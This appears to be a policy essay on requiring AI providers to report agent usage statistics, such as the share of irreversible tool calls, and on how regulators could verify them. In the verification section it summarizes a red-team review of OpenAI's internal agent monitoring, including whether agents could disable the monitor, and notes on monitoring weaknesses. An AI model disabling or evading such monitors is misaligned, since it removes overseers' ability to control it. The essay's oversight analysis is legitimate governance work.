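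After its own incident, Australia also set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it is considering a dedicated AI safety law for 2027. *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the government backed 18 recommendations on AI safety in November. Both governments acted after individual cases, without waiting for any measure of agent use to cross a threshold. An incident can evidently prompt a response even though nobody yet collects usage statistics, but only after a company has found and disclosed it.

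The White House requirement could shorten the delay between discovery and notice, but it doesn't oblige companies to search their records for incidents, and a company that never looks would have nothing to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic found most of the cases in the table by reviewing old transcripts, and Anthropic began its search because a competitor had publicly disclosed incidents.

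## Laws and proposals that would make providers report usage

Even a well-drafted incident rule, which the White House's is not yet, gives a regulator nothing to count in a quarter when companies find no incidents. A deployment-based trigger needs figures from uneventful periods too. Laws and bills on AI "transparency" can involve three quite different duties:

- A development report describes how a company builds and tests a model.
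- An incident report describes a particular event, such as a break-in by an agent.
- A usage report gives figures on ordinary activity over a set period, such as the number of tool calls and how many were irreversible.

Suppose a provider finishes training a model in March. Between April and June its agents make 20 million irreversible tool calls, and in May one of them breaks into a hospital's booking system. A development report would cover the training, and an incident report would cover the break-in if anyone noticed it. Only a usage report would include the number of irreversible tool calls, which the example trigger needs.

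### What existing rules require

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) describes a proposed US rule that would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to report regularly on their development work, their cybersecurity and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do something dangerous). The rule would not have covered what customers' agents do. The proposal followed an executive order from President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the Commerce Department never made the rule final.

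California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must list the model's intended uses, so a company can write "coding and office work" without revealing whether customers use the model to trade shares. Every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are the closest the law comes to requiring regular usage reports, but they don't cover customers' use and need not include any counts.

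SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, covering only catastrophic harm, injuries or deaths that result from tampering with a model's weights or from loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The Medicare breach injured nobody and would probably not have qualified.

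New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Both state laws apply only to model developers, so neither would make a cloud host report on the agents that run on its service. Illinois's SB 315 also requires outside evaluations, but evaluators test the model and don't measure how customers use it.

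California still has choices to make about how it carries out SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect those choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. If the state invited developers to add a few counts to their quarterly summaries, other governments might do the same.

The EU AI Act requires providers of models that pose systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents. Its code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI has reported at least one case to the EU's AI Office, but it finds important limits in the duty to report. The code also lists privacy-preserving logging as one way to monitor a model after release.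 Signatories use such monitoring to assess their own risks but have no duty to send the AI Office regular counts from it.

Since August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to demand any information it needs to assess whether a provider of a general-purpose model complies with the Act. A provider that refuses or gives false answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could argue that a provider cannot assess the risks of its agents without knowing how often they take irreversible actions, and ask for that number. But it would have to justify each request as necessary for assessing compliance, whereas a trigger needs the same figures every quarter. A provider that had never counted irreversible actions might also reply that it had no figure.

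| Rule | Development | Incidents | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department proposal, 2024 (never final) | Development work, cybersecurity, red-teaming | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 | Safety framework and a report at release | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Risk summaries on the developer's internal use |
| RAISE Act | Safety framework | 72 hours | Not covered |
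| EU AI Act and code | Documentation and risk assessments | Two to 15 days | Only on request, to assess compliance |

None of these rules requires a company to report regularly on the number or kinds of actions its customers' agents take. The EU's Digital Services Act does require usage reporting, but only of the number of users.

### Proposals that come closer

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, by Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, has the most detailed list of usage data that governments could request. They suggest that companies hosting models report the total volume of use, broken down by industry and region. Companies that build products on the models would report what people use them for and how much the products rely on tools. This would cover cloud hosts, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out. Tool use is closest to the example trigger,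 although the list does not separate reversible actions from irreversible ones.

Each item on the list has a drawback. Figures by industry could show competitors gaps in the market, and the specific tools a product uses may be proprietary. If companies have to report how many accounts they close for misuse, they have a reason to detect less of it. Reporting the share of actions that are irreversible poses the same problem, because a provider could lower that share by choosing a classifier that misses more of them.

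Governments could request these data informally or compel companies to supply them. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop point out that the UK's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and that the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the office require businesses to answer surveys. The UK might therefore be able to collect totals on agent use without a new AI law.

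*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader scheme in which the information developers give governments would include "usage trends and statistics". Competitors and outside experts would receive reports on risks and safeguards, but not the usage figures. Developers could start reporting voluntarily, or a law could require them to. Kolt and colleagues do not define the statistics, and they leave open whether companies should report on fixed dates or when a model crosses a threshold.

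Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has focused on how AI companies use AI themselves. In October it proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Its August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), describes such a system in detail. The system would cover developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have either used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model or started such a training run. They would file confidential reports every quarter and report any major change within four business days of discovering it.

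The design of these filings would suit a usage report, although the filings themselves would not cover customers' agents. They rely on numbers an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person reviewed. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' time the AI replaced, would only supplement these numbers. A usage report on customers' agents could include a comparable number, such as the share of sessions with automatic approval turned on.

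The four-day notice would also give regulators earlier warning than quarterly reports. If those reports were due 30 days after the quarter ended, a regulator might not learn about a surge in the first week until nearly four months later. With the notice, a provider that expected to exceed the threshold could warn the regulator within days, and the quarterly figure would later show whether it did.

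Bills in Congress focus less on use. H.R. 8094, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set rules for publishing information about training data and algorithms. Companies would also have to disclose whether they collect user data while a model is running, according to the sponsor's statement on Capitol Releases. They would also report the computing power used to train and run the model, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Computing power could roughly indicate how heavily people use a model, but it would not distinguish a long chat from an agent making payments.

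In September, four senators from both parties introduced another transparency bill for the FTC to enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). A House draft bill from June would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at model development (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A state law on usage reports might survive that ban because it concerns deployment, though companies would probably challenge it in court.

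Senate proposals on agents come closer to requiring usage reports. S. 5051 would require agents to keep auditable records. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents, described in CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. But neither measure would give a regulator regular totals of agent usage, because a registry shows only which agents exist and the auditable records may stay with the companies that keep them.

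Among company proposals, Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework comes closest to requiring providers to report usage, since it calls for reporting requirements that would help governments track AI adoption. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law proposes public transparency reports on how companies assess severe risks, apply safeguards and decide on releases. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that the blueprint doesn't specify the reports' fields, their schedule or where companies would file them. The blueprint also doesn't specify who would settle disputes over what a company may redact. Khan recommends that companies file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator.

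| Proposal | Who reports | What | To whom | How often | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop | Model hosts and product companies | Volume, industry, region, purpose, tool use | Governments | On request or as a regular data feed | Mostly totals; chat logs only with users' consent |
| Kolt and colleagues | Frontier developers | Areas of use, tasks, usage trends | Governments | Left open | Withheld from competitors and outside experts |
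| Americans for Responsible Innovation | The largest developers | Automation of their own research | A federal regulator | Quarterly, and within four business days of a major change | Exempt from public records requests; some public summaries |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Frontier developers | Risk assessments, safeguards, release decisions | The public | Not specified | Companies redact their own reports |

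### A one-page usage report

The form below combines features of these proposals with the fields that the example trigger needs. The entries are invented.

| Field | Example entry | Privacy risk | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | January–March 2027 | None | Public |
| Definition of "irreversible" and classifier version | Both unchanged since last quarter | None | Public |
| Tool calls by customers' agents | 2,000,000,000 | Very low | Public |
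| Calls classified, chosen at random | 1,000,000 | Very low | Public |
| Classified calls flagged as irreversible | 9,600 (0.96%) | Very low | Public |
| Classifier's error rates | Catches 80%; wrongly flags 0.1% | Low in the report, but people must read calls to measure them | Public |
| Share corrected for errors | 1.08% | Very low | Public |
| Share of flagged calls from automated runs | 35% | Very low | Public |
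| Flagged calls by type of action | Messages 70%, payments 12%, deletions 8%, other 10% | Moderate if a type is rare | Public above a minimum size |
| Flagged calls by customers' industry | Retail 30%, finance 18%, others in an annex | Moderate; may expose a dominant customer | Regulator |
| Share of flagged calls from the ten largest accounts | 22% | High; may identify a business | Regulator |
| Calls excluded as tests or fraud | 1.5% of all calls | Low | Regulator |
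| Use that the provider cannot count | Names of cloud hosts; customers that hold their own records | Low, but commercially sensitive | Regulator |
| The company's own agents, counted separately | 300,000,000 calls; 0.7% irreversible | Low for the public; some for staff | Regulator |

In this example, the raw share of 0.96% is below the 1% threshold, but the corrected share of 1.08% is above it. The rule would have to specify in advance which share counts, or the provider would argue for the lower figure and the regulator for the higher one.

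The form leaves out written descriptions of what customers did, since attackers can exploit these more easily than any other part of a published analysis. The riskiest remaining fields are those that break the total into smaller groups. If one airline accounts for most of the irreversible calls in its industry, the industry's figure is close to the airline's own. The regulator needs these breakdowns to find out why a share has risen, but the public doesn't need them to judge whether the provider crossed the threshold.

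Companies that serve models should have to file once their tool calls exceed a set volume. The training thresholds in the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation make sense for reports on AI research, but they would exempt a hosting company that runs other developers' open-weight models and trains none of its own. The regulator would use the field for uncounted use to identify which cloud hosts to ask for separate reports.

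### Why voluntary reports may not be enough

Without a law, companies choose which questions about usage to answer. Anthropic's 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is public because the company decided to study them, and it could stop next year. A voluntary system would also tend to miss the figures that matter most. Suppose three providers with equal traffic have irreversible-action shares of 0.5%, 0.8% and 1.4%. If the third withholds its figure, the regulator sees an average of 0.65% and no provider above the threshold, while the true average is 0.9%. Withholding the figure might arouse suspicion, but a company can always cite customer confidentiality.

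Competition makes even well-meaning companies hesitate to report usage. Kolt and colleagues note that developers may hold back unless they know competitors will accept the same business risks. A law removes much of this problem because all providers have to file at the same time. A provider with a high share would still look bad, but its competitors would have to reveal their figures too.

Developers' record on past promises is another reason for doubt. Americans for Responsible Innovation claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have weakened their safety promises or found ways around them over the past two years. The group campaigns for federal rules, so it has an interest in making this claim. But a trigger would have to last through many years and changes of management, and a company can abandon a voluntary commitment whenever it becomes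 inconvenient.

Governments could try voluntary reporting first. CSIS reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop had suggested extending such agreements to data from after release. A trial would show which data fields companies can fill in reliably, and a legislature could then require them.

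A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee informative answers either, so the format of the report matters. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that standardised disclosures could increase trust in AI and speed its adoption, much as financial reporting standards strengthened securities markets. Fixed numerical fields, such as the number of calls flagged as irreversible, also leave less room for evasion than open-ended descriptions, where a company can call its safeguards industry-leading.

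Requiring companies to report may also discourage them from looking closely. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety tests could lead some developers to test less rigorously, and they propose protecting companies that report from legal liability. Americans for Responsible Innovation would not grant immunity from liability, but it would protect companies that correct mistakes in good faith and would never penalise a truthful disclosure alone. Under the example trigger, a provider that honestly reported 1.08% would face an outside review, which costs money and may feel like a penalty. A regulator could reduce this deterrent by imposing no fines unless the review uncovered a separate violation, and by requiring every provider to test its classifier in the same way.

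### Trade secrets, cost and weak government capacity

Confidential filing addresses most of the concern that rivals would learn about a provider's customers. But Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop point out that full confidentiality in other industries has sometimes created conflicts between commercial interests and public safety, and that limited publication can promote competition. Publishing the overall share while keeping industry figures confidential would be a reasonable compromise.

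Combined figures can reveal trade secrets too. If only two providers serve hospitals and the regulator publishes a total of 5 million irreversible calls, the provider with 2 million can work out that its rival had 3 million. Khan puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five, so many industry totals could have this problem. The regulator would need to set a minimum number of companies per published figure, just as providers need a minimum number of accounts per cluster.

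Companies' complaints about cost are largely about duplicated work. They have asked for a single federal guideline instead of several state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). One standard form would address that complaint, and a large provider could probably afford the work itself. At the price Tamkin and colleagues estimated for Clio in 2024, classifying a million calls with 10,000 tokens of context each would cost about $4,500.

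Human checks would cost more. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, staff would need to check about 15,000 reversible calls. At two minutes per call and $60 an hour, that comes to $30,000 a quarter. Classifying all 2 billion calls in the example would cost about $9 million at the same model price, so requiring a complete count would be much harder to justify than accepting a random sample. A small host might struggle even with the sample, which is another reason to exempt companies below a certain volume.

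Governments may also lack the staff to use what they receive. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, calls for a CAISI budget of at least $84 million a year. Khan warns that OpenAI's proposed evaluations would be binding only as far as CAISI could keep up with new models. Reading a usage report takes less expertise, because anyone can compare 1.08% with 1%. The regulator would need experts to find out why the share rose or whether the provider counted correctly. If no office has a duty to read the reports, even a clear figure could sit unread, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did for 36 hours.

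Agreeing on definitions could take longer than hiring. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. The meaning of "irreversible" could cause similar arguments, for example over whether a refundable payment counts. A regulator could begin with actions that are easy to classify, such as sent messages and completed payments with no refund period, and add harder cases later. The early figures would understate the true share but would be comparable between providers.

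### Whether totals answer the surveillance objection

Civil-liberties groups have reason to worry about any law that makes AI companies tell governments what people do, but the published result of the example trigger gives them little to object to. Nobody can recover the bakery owner's email from a count of 9,600 flagged calls in a sample of a million, and a provider that wanted a formal privacy guarantee could add noise without changing the result much.

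That protection weakens as a government asks for more detail. Dividing the same 9,600 calls among 50 states, 20 industries and 10 types of action would produce a table of 10,000 cells, with fewer than one call per cell on average. Many cells would describe a single action by a single customer. Minimum group sizes would remove most of those cells, but officials could still recover some of them by making overlapping requests and subtracting one total from another.

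Totals can also harm a group without identifying any of its members. Suppose a government required providers to report how many messages agents had sent to organise protests, by city and week. The police could use those totals to decide which march to suppress, even if they identified no one. Counting over larger groups or adding more noise would not help, because the government wanted information about the group, not its individual members.

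The reporting system would make such a request easy to fulfil, because a provider whose classifier already reads a sample of tool calls every quarter can answer a new question by changing the classifier's instructions. Reporting only totals therefore addresses the fear that officials will read people's messages, but not the fear that they will misuse their power to choose the questions.

The law would have to limit that power. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes setting the broad categories of disclosure in statute and leaving the details to regulators. For usage reports, a legislature could go further by listing every field in the statute, prohibiting requests for account-level data under the same law, and requiring a public process before anyone adds a question. Publishing the blank form would let outsiders see what the government asks, even if some answers stay confidential.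 A government willing to ignore its own laws could still misuse the system, so the objection is strongest where courts and the press are weak.

Providers could report to a national statistics office, which is usually better insulated from the police than an AI regulator is. But statistics offices generally promise not to pass one company's answers to enforcement agencies, and a trigger requires telling a regulator which provider exceeded the threshold. A law could make a narrow exception that lets the office pass on a provider's name and corrected share once that share exceeds 1%. The regulator would then have to obtain the more sensitive fields during the review.

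## How reported figures could be checked

A law can require a provider to report what share of its agents' tool calls were irreversible. If the provider reports 0.95%, the regulator has to decide whether to believe that figure. This depends on whether the definition of "irreversible" is sound, whether the logs cover all of the provider's traffic, and whether the provider calculated the figure correctly from those logs.

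A good answer to one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Suppose a provider's own API handled 1,000,000 tool calls and its classifier correctly found 9,500 irreversible ones, so the provider correctly calculates a share of 0.95%. If customers made another 500,000 calls through a cloud host, 7,500 of them irreversible, the share across both is 1.13%. And if the definition of "irreversible" left out 1,000 "refundable" payments to sellers who never give refunds, the share on the provider's own API was 1.05%.

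| Method | Is the definition sound? | Do the logs cover all traffic? | Is the calculation right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers who see only totals | Partly, because they can ask their own questions | No | No, because the provider runs the analysis |
| Reviewers with confidential access | Yes | Yes, if they can inspect the systems | Yes, if they can inspect the logs |
| Trusted hardware | No | No | Yes |
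| Revenue and computing power | No | Only if a large part is missing | No |
| Legal liability | Only if the law fixes the definition | Makes omissions costly but doesn't find them | Makes errors costly but doesn't find them |

### What outside researchers could test

In a spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three institutions design their own studies of Claude usage data. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own data by external researchers. Groups at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR studied about 250,000 from Claude Code. All the conversations came from consumer plans, so the pilot could not check the 0.8% figure for irreversible calls, which was based on API data.

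The contracts gave the researchers real independence. Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, its own confidential information, accuracy, and details that might help people break its rules. It could not block a finding for being embarrassing. But Anthropic chose groups it already knew, paid for the runs, drew the samples, and read every cluster description before passing it on. The researchers had to trust that Anthropic's samples were random and complete.

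They could test definitions, though. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. This is consistent with the 0.8%, because a request for legal advice can be consequential even if Claude takes no action. But if a legislature replaced "irreversible" with "consequential" in the example trigger and counted conversations, every provider with similar customers would immediately face a review.

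Badly worded questions are the main weakness of this kind of research. Suppose a researcher asks whether the assistant helped with an irreversible action. Claude might answer "yes" both for an agent that sent a resignation letter and for a chatbot that only drafted one. A result of 6% would look believable. Reading 20 of the conversations would reveal the mistake, but the privacy rules forbid that. Anthropic's staff refine their questions over several weeks, but the outside partners could not, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

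Anthropic removed all the Oxford group's results for one question because it strongly suspected that a misphrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. An error that produced sensible-looking categories would have been harder to notice.

Testing a question on cases with known answers can help. METR used Claude to estimate how long coding tasks would take without AI, and found that the estimates correlated with times recorded in an earlier study of developers. A regulator could similarly test a question about irreversible actions on staged agent sessions in which testers know what can be undone. This would catch a bad question without exposing customer data, though questions that worked on public chats have failed on real Claude traffic.

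The researchers also received incomplete results. Anthropic redacted or removed clusters containing 4.28% of conversations in the Stanford study, 3.85% in the Oxford study and 2.96% in METR's, usually because the descriptions revealed how users had got around its safeguards. Such gaps could matter when a figure is close to a threshold. A trigger based on simple counts could avoid the problem, because Anthropic's redactions applied to written descriptions.

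The work was also slow. The partnerships started in February, and when Anthropic published the data in August, two of the three groups had not finished their write-ups. A study like this could test a definition once a year but could not verify a quarterly figure before the next one was due.

### What reviewers with confidential access found

METR and others reviewed AI companies several times in 2026 with access to private material. These reviews did not cover customers' agents, but they show that a review's usefulness depends heavily on what the reviewer is allowed to see and publish.

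*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the exercise closest to a test of coverage. For three weeks, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined how OpenAI monitors the agents it uses internally. They could read the company's code, the monitor's prompts and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They focused on what fraction of agent activity the system monitors and whether an agent could disable it, and they found several new vulnerabilities. A regulator would need the same kind of work to learn what fraction of tool calls reaches the classifier.

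METR had much less information for its October review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal risk report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

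Someone who had only the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring. Because Anthropic wrote both versions, comparing them can show that a summary was too favorable, but not that the underlying logs were wrong. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, but readers learned this only because METR published the terms.

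METR had closer access to the evidence for a second review, published in November. This review concerned an actual threshold, Anthropic's early warning line for how much AI speeds up the company's own research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the line.

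Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A provider with an irreversible share of 0.985% would be similarly close to the threshold. A rule should require the provider to report the share and its margin of error, because a statement that the share is below the threshold doesn't show how close it is.

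The threshold itself can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes since the previous report. There may be good reasons for such a change, but a company that sets its own threshold can revise it when it is close to reaching it. If the trigger is set in law, only the legislature or regulator should be able to change it.

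METR had greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but more was redacted. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so the public can rely on METR's judgement but has no way to check it.

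This is less of a problem for a usage figure, because a reviewer could confirm that the correct share lies between 0.9% and 1.0% without describing any customer, much as a financial auditor signs a company's accounts without publishing its invoices. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that plans to audit AI companies are premature because the companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Her objection is persuasive for a claim such as "our models are unlikely to seize control", but it applies much less to a count with a fixed definition. This is one argument for basing a trigger on a measure as crude as irreversible tool calls.

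Access is improving. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team. It also gave them company hardware and a place to work, and it has no veto over their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026). Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, notes that this raises questions about independent oversight. Reviewers who rely on a company for workspace and access may hesitate to write something that would make them lose it. A law could reduce that pressure by giving reviewers a right of access that the company can't withdraw.

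One company's consent does not have to set the limit either. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so competitors can accept the same reviewer. Preparing for a review can also be useful in itself, as it was when Anthropic found its fourth break-in that way.

### How trusted hardware proves which program ran

Reviewers have to see private data to check a calculation. Trusted hardware offers a way to check it without showing the data to anyone. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes Google's version, which it built to study how people use AI tools. The company receives only totals, with enough noise added to satisfy differential privacy. The process works roughly like this:

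1. A user's device encrypts the data before uploading it and specifies which programs may process it.
2. Google starts a processing program inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read. Google uses technology from AMD and Intel.
3. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single line. It signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
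4. A separate program, which also runs in trusted hardware, holds the decryption keys. It checks the signature and releases a key only if the fingerprint matches an approved program.
5. Inside the isolated area, a language model answers a set question about each item, such as its topic. Another program adds up the answers, adds noise and releases the totals.
6. Outsiders can inspect the published source code, compile it themselves and check that they get the same fingerprint.

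If Google secretly replaced the program with one that copied users' messages, the fingerprint would change and the new program would get no key. A regulator could use the same mechanism to confirm that a provider ran the agreed classifier with the agreed instructions and reported the result unaltered. This would show whether the calculation was right and stop the provider from secretly switching to a more lenient classifier between quarters.

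A hardware certificate would show which program produced a figure, but not whether that program received all the data. Suppose a provider handles 100 million tool calls, of which 1.2 million are irreversible. It gives the trusted program only 80 million of the calls, including 700,000 irreversible ones. The program correctly calculates a share of 0.875%, and the hardware correctly certifies the program that produced it. The true share is 1.2%, but the certificate contains no information about the 20 million calls the program never received.

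Google's design partly protects against selective reporting, because the data arrive encrypted from users' devices and Google can't read them to pick out inconvenient records. But an agent provider has to process requests in readable form to run the model, so it could remove inconvenient ones before counting.

To detect omitted requests, a single trusted gateway could number every request in order, and the counting program could reject any batch with a missing number. To hide requests, the provider would then need a second route to the model that bypassed the gateway. Trusted hardware can't rule out such a route by itself, so a human reviewer would have to look for one. The hardware also can't be used to check whether the program defines "irreversible" sensibly, because a fingerprint identifies a program whether or not its instructions are good. A provider that owns the machines can also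 physically tamper with them, which makes it harder to defend against than a hacker on the internet.

The same technology might eventually improve the definition. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running generative models in trusted hardware for several parties and producing tamper-resistant evidence of what the models did. An exchange and a provider could each supply encrypted records, and a program could then count the executed trades without either company seeing the other's data.

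A regulator could also use trusted hardware to verify which program counted the calls in records that customers hold themselves. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) cites an OpenAI white paper, dated 22 September, on Private Safety Processing, the company's system for analysing such records.

### What revenue and computing power can reveal

Providers keep other records that should match a usage report. If a provider reports that its agents processed 2 trillion tokens in a quarter, and it charges an average of $5 per million tokens, its revenue from those agents should be $10 million.

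Suppose the accounts show $14 million instead. The report may have left out 800 billion tokens, perhaps because the provider forgot to include a cloud host or a product. Or the average price may have been $7 per million tokens, or $4 million may have come from flat-rate subscriptions. The regulator would know what to ask about, but couldn't conclude from the discrepancy alone that anything was wrong.

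The average price can change even if the price list doesn't. At $2.50 per million tokens for text that the model reads and $15 for text that it writes, an average of $5 means that the model wrote a fifth of the tokens. If agents start reading longer files and the written share falls to a tenth, the same 2 trillion tokens bring in $7.5 million, a quarter less than expected, even if the report is complete.

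Matching figures are weak evidence too, because a provider could get below the threshold by hiding very little. At 10,000 tokens per call, 2 trillion tokens amount to 200 million calls. If 2.2 million of those calls are irreversible, the irreversible share is 1.1%. The provider could bring it below 1% by leaving out about 202,000 irreversible calls, worth roughly $10,000 of its $10 million revenue. Labelling those calls as reversible instead would leave no gap in revenue.

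Computing power provides an even rougher check. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two operations per token for each active parameter. A model with 100 billion active parameters would therefore need 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to process 2 trillion tokens. About 260 chips could do this in a quarter at 200 trillion operations per second each, or about 520 at half that speed. A large provider has far more chips and also uses them for training, so an outsider could not tell whether a few hundred had been serving unreported agents. The check might still expose a provider that reported only a small fraction of its total traffic.

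Billing records are more useful than total revenue for checking reported usage. A provider wants to charge for every token, and customers complain if it charges for too many, so both have a reason to keep the records accurate. A reviewer could pick 50 business customers at random and compare their invoices with the calls the usage report attributes to them. A routing service such as OpenRouter, which counts the tokens it sends to each provider, could independently check the figures for the traffic it handles.

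A regulator could also make test calls by opening ordinary accounts, having agents send emails to addresses it controls, and later checking whether those calls appear in the data behind the report. In the example above, the provider would have to leave out about 9% of its irreversible calls. If it chose them at random, the chance that 50 test emails would all appear in the data is about 0.8%. Harmless test calls would be nearly useless, since the provider has no reason to hide them. The method fails if the provider recognises the regulator's accounts, or if the provider leaves out a few large customers entirely, in which case the invoices are a better check.

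### User counts under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act already attaches legal consequences to a usage figure. Online platforms must publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least every six months, and authorities can demand the calculation behind this number. The Commission can fine a very large service up to 1% of its annual turnover for supplying incorrect or misleading information, and up to 6% for breaking the Act's main duties.

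The annual audits that ChatGPT now faces under the Act cover the duty to publish user numbers, so an outside auditor should eventually examine OpenAI's count. OpenAI will also have to pay a yearly supervisory fee based partly on the number of users.

The fashion retailer Zalando reported more than 83 million EU users but argued that only about 30 million had been exposed to products from outside sellers, the part of its business that made it a platform. In September 2025, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission could count every user, because Zalando couldn't identify which ones had been exposed. A usage rule could apply the same principle by counting a call as irreversible whenever the provider can't tell whether it was reversible. This would give providers a reason to improve their records.

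A week later, the same court annulled the Commission's decisions on the fees for Meta and TikTok. The Commission had set out its user-counting method in those decisions, and the court held that it should have adopted the method as a general rule. This is a reason to settle the counting method for the example trigger in legislation before any provider comes near 1%.

The period a figure covers matters as much as the method used to produce it. In the table, regular users appear every week and occasional users appear one week in four.

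| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Regular users | 70 million | 40 million |
| Occasional users | 40 million | 60 million |
| Users in a typical week | 80 million | 55 million |
| Users in a month | 110 million | 100 million |

If A advertises 80 million weekly users and B advertises 100 million monthly users, B looks larger even if A has more users by either measure. Multiplying A's weekly users by four doesn't give its monthly users, because it counts people who use A every week four times.

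The same mistake is easy to make with OpenAI's public figures. The company said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide. It also declared 159.1 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT, a figure that covers only search. Dividing the EU figure by the worldwide one gives about 13%, but this is not a meaningful estimate of Europe's share because the worldwide figure is weekly and covers everything. Tool calls are easier to handle because each one happens only once, so four weekly totals can be added together.

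### What securities law adds

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic had filed its registration statement (S-1) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission by late October. Its shares began trading on 19 November. Investors who buy shares covered by a registration statement can sue the company over a materially false statement in it without proving intent to deceive. For later statements, they generally have to show intent or recklessness. The chief executive and finance chief must also certify the company's quarterly and annual reports.

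Under SEC guidance from 2020, companies that publish performance measures, such as user numbers, should explain how they calculate them and disclose any important change in method. If Anthropic included its irreversible share in SEC filings, it would be expected to disclose a significant change of classifier. But securities law doesn't require it to publish the figure, and its financial auditors don't normally check usage statistics.

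Errors in those statistics can last for years. In 2022, Twitter, then a listed company, disclosed that it had been overcounting its daily users since 2019 because it counted several linked accounts as active when someone had used only one of them. The overcount reached about 1.9 million users, just under 1% of the total. Securities law concerns what matters to investors, and few of them would care about a difference that small. But for a provider close to a regulatory threshold, a 1% error could decide whether a review takes place.

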